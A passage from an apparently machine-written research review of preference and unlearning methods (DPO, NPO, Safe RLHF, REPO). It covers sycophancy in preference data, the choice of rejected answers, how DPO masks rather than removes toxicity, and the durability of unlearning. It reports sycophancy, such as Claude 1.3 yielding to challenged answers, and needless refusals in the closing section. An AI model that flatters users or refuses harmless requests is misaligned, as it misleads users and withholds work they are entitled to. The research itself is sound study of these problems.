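The bias may also be fixable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each response agreed with them. The table shows the share of cases in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

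| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The last column is more worrying, because agreeing with a valid claim is often appropriate. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models, strongly favoured agreement even when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. The annotators for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred less agreement in such cases. The difference suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on whom developers ask and how, and developers can change both without giving up comparisons.

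Cheng instead favours Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles, many of them prohibitions. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues as evidence that this method made Claude less sycophantic than other models, but their results don't show this. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer, and GPT-4 was the least swayed when users suggested a wrong answer.

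### Safe RLHF as a division of labour

Researchers had already built a system much like the one in Cheng's concession. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then to rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

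A reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. A separate cost model $C$ learns from the harm labels. For a more harmful answer $y_1$ and a less harmful answer $y_2$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them.

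Training then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \leq 0$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To enforce the limit, the training program subtracts the cost, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward. The weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is safe enough, so training doesn't keep pushing the model towards refusing everything.

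Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B. Human raters judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The final model also did much better in comparisons of helpfulness. Very low or very high fixed weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate fixed weights still did worse than the adjustable weight.

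The later rounds added prompts that testers had designed to provoke harmful answers, so separate labels don't account for the whole improvement. For a more direct test, Dai and colleagues had workers label the first round's answers with one overall preference instead. Conventional training on those labels made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less.

The labelling results only partly support Cheng. Workers agreed more often when they judged safety and helpfulness separately, but they agreed slightly less about safety (66.53%) than about helpfulness (69.00%). On test data pooled from all three rounds, the cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 85.83% accuracy but ranked pairs by harm with only 70.44% accuracy. The reward model ranked pairs by helpfulness with 73.95% accuracy. Yes-or-no judgments may therefore be easier to learn than comparisons, but harm was no easier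 to compare than helpfulness.

The comparisons were also necessary, because harmlessness improved much less when training used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. So although Safe RLHF separates two standards of judgment, it still learns about harm partly by comparing pairs of responses.

A limit on average cost can allow serious failures. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies the limit when $d$ is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps the separate labels but replaces the limit with a safety guarantee that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against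 cost during generation.

### A tenfold difference on multiple-choice questions

None of this measures how much a model learns from one rejection compared with one approval. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, designed an experiment to do that. They trained two small sets of extra weights on the same base model, one to imitate correct answers to questions and the other to imitate wrong answers. The system then scores each option $a$ for a question $q$ by

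$$\log p^+(a \mid q) - \log p^-(a \mid q)$$

and picks the highest. The subtraction resembles DExperts, but it chooses among answers that already exist. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that the system is hard to use for writing text.

They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short description. The table shows accuracy in percent.

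| Model | ARC, no training | ARC, correct answers | ARC, both | HellaSwag, no training | HellaSwag, correct answers | HellaSwag, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Most of the improvement came suddenly, between 64 and 256 wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight training steps and raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The claim that a negative example can be worth ten times as much as a positive one is based on this difference. The result was similar when the untrained base model replaced the model trained on correct answers, so the system hardly needed positive examples.

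The wrong answers can't have taught the model much science. Learning which of four options is correct provides 2 bits of information, while learning that one is wrong provides only about 0.4. Hamdan and Yuret think the model had already learned many of the answers and the negative examples helped bring this knowledge out. On test questions, the part of the system trained on wrong answers became more likely to give other plausible wrong answers and less likely to give correct ones, even though it had never trained on a correct answer.

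The factor of ten may not hold generally, for several reasons. Every test prompt began with 25 correctly answered questions, so the prompt had already given the model some of what positive training could teach it. Subtraction also helps for reasons that have little to do with mistakes. When the wrong answers came from a different test, such as "is playing the piano" for a question about chemical compounds, accuracy on ARC still reached 70%. Subtracting that model's scores may simply correct for how common a phrase is. Since a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, training on them may also partly teach a model to recognise machine-written text.

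The type of wrong answer made a large difference. Wrong options from the same question, plausible mistakes that Hamdan and Yuret call "near misses", worked better than answers to other science questions or text from unrelated tests.

### Which wrong answers to train on

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes using reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce near misses, in this case convincing but wrong solutions to maths problems. A solution earned the highest reward if its final answer was wrong but its format was correct and other models rated its reasoning highly. The researchers then used these solutions as the rejected half of DPO pairs for models that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

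| Rejected answers used for DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reinforcement learning only) | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| Wrong answers from ordinary sampling | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| Deliberately plausible wrong answers | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

Plausible mistakes worked better in DPO than ordinary ones for every model, and ordinary ones left every model worse than it had been before that training. But the improvement over reinforcement learning alone was only a quarter to half a point. The abstract's figure of 2.03 points matches the larger Qwen model's gap between this method and a weaker one that had the model imitate wrong solutions.

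A larger experiment suggests a different conclusion. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to write code. Each model first imitated about 76,000 correct solutions from GPT-4o, then trained with DPO on about 24,000 other problems. For each of these problems, the approved answer was another GPT-4o solution and the rejected answer was a program that failed at least one test. Only the source of the rejected program varied. The table shows the percentage of sampled programs that worked on new problems.

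| Training after imitation | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Imitation of the new approved answers | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| DPO, model's own wrong answers | 52.7 | 58.2 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| DPO, gibberish as rejected answers | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| DPO, wrong answers from the best smaller model | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Cai and colleagues found that wrong answers from smaller models helped more than a model's own mistakes in all 18 combinations they tried, and took less compute to generate. For the three smallest models they trained, using the model's own mistakes was worse than ignoring rejected answers altogether.

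Part of this benefit did not depend on the particular mistake. When Cai and colleagues paired incorrect programs with problems they were not written for, the results were still 0.7 to 1.3 points better than with gibberish. When they also shuffled the words of those programs, so that the code was no longer valid, an advantage of about half a point or more remained. The models seem to have learned partly from the general features of weak code.

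Cai and colleagues explain the rest by the probability that the reference model assigns to a rejected answer. Suppose a task requires the largest number in a list, which a program can find with `max(xs)`. The wrong answer `min(xs)` differs from it in the one choice that determines whether the answer is correct. Another wrong answer, `max(0, max(xs))`, fails only when every number is negative. Most of it is correct, so penalising it also discourages the correct part. Models that have just been trained to imitate good solutions make many mistakes of this second kind and assign them high probability.

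To test this, Cai and colleagues sampled eight wrong programs per problem from the same source and selected either the more likely or the less likely ones, matching them for length and the share of tests passed. Training on the less likely programs gave better results for every source. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, for example, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 63.1% with the less likely programs and 61.9% with the more likely ones.

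This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that penalties on unlikely outputs cause squeezing, because "unlikely" covers a wide range. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the typical probability per token (the geometric mean) was about 92% for its own wrong answers and 68% for those of the smallest Qwen source. Gradient-Gated DPO, which is designed to prevent squeezing, weakens the penalty mainly when this probability is near or below 10%. The best rejected answers may therefore be of intermediate probability, different enough from good answers to give a clear contrast but still likely enough to penalise safely.

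The two studies of rejected answers are also easier to reconcile than they seem. The maths researchers used other models to judge plausibility, and those models can rate a solution as plausible even if the model in training is not especially likely to produce it. The researchers didn't report that likelihood, so it is hard to tell how much their plausible mistakes differ from the ones Cai and colleagues recommend.

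### When the approved answer matters more

For general conversation, improving the approved answers seems to help much more than changing the rejected ones. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to sort several answers to each prompt into five levels of quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of these levels and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a fixed competitor. Before DPO, the model won 12.7% of comparisons.

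| Quality of the answer that varies | Approved answer varies, rejected answer is the worst | Rejected answer varies, approved answer is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | |

Better approved answers raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by less than three. Pan and colleagues explain this with the distribution that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions that the approved and rejected answers come from, and the two are drawn independently, it is

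$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose two sets of rejected answers differ only in which terrible answers they contain. Terrible answers have almost no probability under $\pi_w$, so the ratio for them is close to zero with either set, and the trained model is nearly the same.

Pan and colleagues also found that DPO did little better than simply imitating the approved answers when the rejected ones came from the model in training. On their larger dataset, the win rates were 37.6% for DPO and 35.8% for imitation. This fits the coding results, where a model's own mistakes were the least useful. But in the maths experiment in the first section, whether the rejected answer was correct mattered slightly more than whether the approved one was, so which answer matters more probably varies with the task.

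The answer also depends on what the model has already learned. In the coding experiment, imitating the first 76,000 approved solutions raised scores by 5.4 to 9.8 points. Imitating another 24,000 changed scores by −0.2 to 1.6 points, and using DPO to include the best rejected answers to those same problems added a further 1.0 to 2.5. For three of the four models, the rejections added more than the extra approvals did, but only after the models had learned from many good examples.

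## Whether learned avoidance generalises and lasts

Most of the experiments so far tested a model soon after training, often on prompts much like the ones it had trained on. A developer who wants protection needs the model to produce fewer bad outputs on new kinds of prompt, and to keep doing so after it is later trained on something else. The training also shouldn't make the model much less capable or much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

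A method can easily pass one of these tests by failing another. In Korbak and colleagues' pretraining experiments, for example, the model trained with unlikelihood resisted adversarial prompts about toxicity far better than models trained with the other methods, but it was bad at predicting ordinary text.

A researcher could test whether separating the signals protects better by training one copy of a model on rejections alone and another on pairs containing the same rejections. Both copies would get the same amount of computation and then go through all three tests. Matching the computation is awkward because a pairwise method processes two responses for every prompt. No one seems to have published the full comparison. Duan and colleagues ran part of it on Alpaca-7B and found that training on rejections alone with the NPO loss reduced harmfulness about as much as DPO on human-labelled pairs.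 Their scores don't show how long the improvement would last.

### How DPO suppresses toxicity

One reason to doubt that it lasts comes from research on what preference training changes inside a model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters. Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and together the neurons add the following to the model's internal representation $x$ of the text:

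$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the text, the value determines what the neuron adds, and $f$ is a fixed function. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from $x$, then selected the 128 value vectors that aligned most closely with the classifier's "toxic" direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely.

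Lee and colleagues then used DPO to make the model prefer non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The model's parameters, including the toxic value vectors, barely changed, but the model activated those vectors less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$, which lowered $x \cdot k_i$ for the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues describe the shift as an offset that bypasses the toxic neurons without removing them.

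Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. They ran the original model with selected neurons set to their average post-DPO activations. If those neurons were responsible, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it does under DPO. The table shows average toxicity scores.

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original, 256 most toxic neurons changed | Original, four larger groups changed |
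|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium and 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved the representation away from the toxic direction, and the others moved it closer.

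The last column is less informative than it looks, because Yang and colleagues put neurons into the four groups only if DPO had made them contribute less to toxicity. Changing all of them was therefore likely to reduce it. The weak effect of the 256 toxic neurons is better evidence against the simpler explanation.

The two papers disagree about how DPO reduces toxicity but agree that the model can still write toxic text. Yang and colleagues call this ability "thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring toxic output back. Both papers suggest that the cause may be the pressure to stay close to the reference model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones. Neither tested this by training without that pressure.

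Theory gives little reason to expect a negative-only loss such as NPO to remove more than DPO does. NPO's gradient is the rejected half of DPO's gradient with a different weight, and both losses depend only on the probabilities of outputs. Under either loss, a model can lower those probabilities by bypassing the toxic neurons. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on GPT-2 Small and found that, on a sample toxic text, both made small changes spread across many words and layers.

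### Whether suppression survives further training

Sepahvand and colleagues also tested durability. They trained models with several methods on the same dataset of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then trained them further on either non-toxic or toxic text. One of the methods was their own, REPO, which gives the two kinds of continuation different jobs. On non-toxic text, a KL term keeps the model's predictions close to the reference model's. Meanwhile, a small classifier tries to tell from the internal representation of each token whether it belongs to a toxic continuation, and the model learns to make the classifier fail:

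$$\min_{\text{model}} \; \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} - (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}$$

The aim is to erase the difference between toxic and non-toxic text inside the model, so that nothing is left to reactivate. The table shows toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, which none of the methods used for training. The original GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513, and the original Gemma-2B scored 0.486.

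| Model and method | Before further training | After non-toxic text | After toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.377 |
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.207 | 0.294 |
| Gemma-2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.453 | 0.461 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.216 | 0.257 |

On GPT-2 Medium, NPO and DPO performed equally well on these new prompts, and their effects were about equally easy to undo. Further training on toxic text restored 52% of the toxicity that NPO had removed and 46% of what DPO had removed, compared with 29% for REPO. Further training on non-toxic text restored only about 5% after NPO or DPO.

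NPO had barely worked on Gemma, so the small later increase in toxicity doesn't show that its effect lasted. On prompts like those in the training data, NPO had even raised toxicity, from 0.208 to 0.247. The DPO figures for Gemma are identical after toxic and non-toxic text on both of the paper's test sets, which could be a reporting error.

Results against adversarial prompts were no more consistent. On GPT-2 Medium, these prompts raised toxicity to 0.347 after NPO and 0.660 after DPO, but on Gemma the scores were 0.472 after NPO and 0.269 after DPO. These results give no general reason to prefer NPO for protection. They are also an imperfect test of learning from rejected responses alone, because Sepahvand and colleagues describe their version of NPO as using the preference pairs.

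REPO had the lowest toxicity after every attack. Since it uses approved and rejected text for different purposes, this is some evidence that separating the two can help. But REPO's loss also acts on internal representations instead of output probabilities, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more. Acting on representations isn't enough by itself. Circuit breakers also do this, but GPT-2 Medium trained with them had a toxicity of 0.678 after further training on toxic text, well above the original model. REPO's inventors produced its results on small models with no safety training, so it needs independent tests on larger ones.

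Research on unlearning facts mostly finds the same fragility. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) examined models that had unlearned facts through gradient ascent, DPO, NPO and two other methods. After further training on a small part of the forgotten data, the models substantially recovered forgotten facts outside that part. Training on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples was enough for most of them to recover some of the forgotten facts. Recovery occurred with both pairwise and negative-only losses.

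*Sleeping Secrets* (2026) is one recent exception. It studies how later fine-tuning can make private details in a model easier to recover. Fine-tuning substantially increased recovery in models that had lost access to the details through ordinary training on other data, but had almost no effect on two versions of GPT-2 Medium trained with NPO. The share of recoverable details rose from 71.0% to 71.3% in one version, which had not hidden much to begin with, and stayed at 32.0% in the other. The paper treats the result as a boundary test on one model and one unlearning method, and it does not compare NPO with a pairwise loss.

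Durability also depends on choices unrelated to approval and rejection, such as the optimiser, the procedure that turns a loss into parameter updates. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) kept the unlearning loss fixed and varied the optimiser, both for NPO and for gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text to keep. With both losses, 100 steps of retraining restored less of the forgotten material when the optimiser had estimated its updates from loss values without computing gradients than with any other optimiser tested. A comparison of two losses can therefore mislead if the researchers used a different optimiser for each.

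### Imitating wrong reasoning

Outside safety, the effects of training with penalties have sometimes carried over well to new tasks. Models trained with NOPO kept most of their improvement on programming benchmarks they hadn't trained on, while models trained with GRPO lost theirs. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect from training on wrong answers, but the models were trained to imitate those answers instead of avoiding them.

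They used Qwen3-8B to write step-by-step solutions to maths problems and sorted them by whether the final answer matched the reference answer. They then fine-tuned one copy of each student model on about 3,600 correct solutions and another on the same number of wrong ones, with the same settings and 20 passes over the data. This is one of the better-controlled comparisons of good and bad examples, although the two sets may differ in total length. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The general tests are MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard.

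| Student model | Maths, trained on correct | Maths, trained on wrong | General tests, trained on correct | General tests, trained on wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Models trained on wrong solutions learned maths about as well as those trained on correct ones, and scored 12 points higher on average on the general tests. When Tian and colleagues trained on answers to MMLU questions instead, the advantage of wrong answers on maths averaged only 2 points, and two of the five models did slightly worse with them.

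A solution with a mistake in it can be useful to imitate and harmful to penalise, because most of its steps may be right. If only the ninth of ten steps is wrong, imitation makes the nine good steps more likely along with the bad one, while a penalty on the whole solution makes all ten less likely. Methods such as NTHR try to fix this problem with penalties. Tian and colleagues' training gives the model no signal that the answer is wrong, so it resembles training on labelled bad text without the labels.

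Tian and colleagues also cite the variety of wrong solutions, which fail in many different ways. Correct solutions tend to look alike, so a model can quickly learn a narrow template from them. The loss fell more slowly on the wrong solutions, which fits this explanation. Models trained on wrong solutions also spread their probability more widely while reasoning and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often. Pei and colleagues saw a similar rise in "Wait" after penalising careless reasoning, although that training pushes a model away from flawed reasoning rather than towards it.

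The large gain from maths may also have a more ordinary explanation, because many of the "wrong" solutions may have been right. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong maths solutions (71%) in a category for faults in the evaluation system. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, which follows the same classification, lists two such faults: an incorrect reference answer and a failure to read the model's answer properly. These solutions may also have come from harder or less standard problems, which would make them more varied. The share was only 23% for the MMLU data, where the advantage was much smaller. Two datasets can't establish a pattern, but the gain from maths is weak evidence that models learn well from mistakes themselves.

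Answer format may also have inflated the gain. The untrained Llama model scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below chance, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected format. For every Qwen model, the two kinds of training also differed most on MMLU-Pro.

The best overall results came from a method that ignores the labels. Tian and colleagues mixed both kinds of solution and gave each one the weight

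$$w = \alpha\big(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is how much the loss on that solution fell since the previous pass, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Solutions on which the model has stopped improving get more weight. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the average on maths from 52.7% to 55.2% and on the general tests from 65.6% to 67.3%, compared with ordinary training on the same mixture.

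The benefit of imitating wrong solutions may also depend on when in training it happens. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* applied the method to three models already trained with reinforcement learning on maths, and the average score fell for all three, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The table shows the change in percentage points, compared with reinforcement learning alone, on the paper's two tests outside maths, ARC (school science) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

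| Model | ARC, wrong solutions imitated | GPQA, wrong solutions imitated | ARC, plausible errors rejected in DPO | GPQA, plausible errors rejected in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.6 | −3.0 | +4.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.1 | +3.5 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.7 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.5 |

Neither use of wrong answers gave a consistent improvement. The changes on GPQA are especially uncertain because the version used has only 198 questions, so a change of three points is about six questions.

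### Lost abilities and needless refusals

There is less evidence about side effects. Yuan reports the most detailed measurements. The training held approved responses steady, but the model still became much worse at sorting queries into categories. Its ability to extract details from filings hardly declined, and its accuracy in writing structured commands for a search tool fell by 3.5 points.

Missing training examples don't explain the pattern. Performance held up on the extraction task, although the preference data contained nothing like it, and got slightly worse on tool commands, although the data included examples of them. Yuan suspects that output format matters, because most of the preference pairs favoured a long analytical answer over a shortened one, while the sorting task requires a single short label. This is still a guess, since it rests on only three tasks.

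The sorting failure also changed during training. Partway through, accuracy had dropped from 93.8% to an average of 58.7%, and a fifth of the outputs weren't valid categories because the model had started to invent its own, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, 11% were invalid and accuracy had recovered to 63.6%, but the share of valid but wrong categories had kept rising. A developer who monitored only the format would have thought the problem was going away. The eight runs, which differed only in their random seed, finished with accuracies from 49% to 77%, so a single run could have been very misleading.

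Careless scoring can also make performance appear to drop when it hasn't. Under exact matching, accuracy on the extraction task seemed to fall to 61.6% midway through training. Nearly all the errors were harmless differences in wording, such as "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". After allowing for them, accuracy was 98.8%.

Yuan didn't compare DPO with a negative-only objective, so these losses may not have come from the penalty on rejected responses. Sepahvand and colleagues did compare DPO with NPO, on Gemma-2B. MMLU accuracy was 42.2% after DPO and 42.3% after NPO, against 41.8% for the original model. This is reassuring for DPO but is weaker evidence about NPO, which had hardly reduced toxicity on that model. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so it could miss the kind of formatting failure that Yuan found.

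Needless refusal is the hardest side effect to judge. In the TOFU experiments, NPO with a retain loss avoided the needless "I don't know" answers that DPO produced, but those experiments tested forgetting facts, not refusing harmful requests. In safety training, Duan and colleagues found that training Alpaca with the NPO loss on rejected responses alone lowered its helpfulness score about as much as DPO on human-labelled pairs did, but a lower score could mean more refusals or just vaguer answers.

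The opposite failure can also happen, as when DPO on pairs of similar refusals made Llama refuse far fewer harmful requests. A direct test would therefore count refusals of both dangerous requests and harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Yuan's tasks included neither kind of request, and Sepahvand and colleagues measured toxicity, fluency and knowledge in models that had never learned to refuse.
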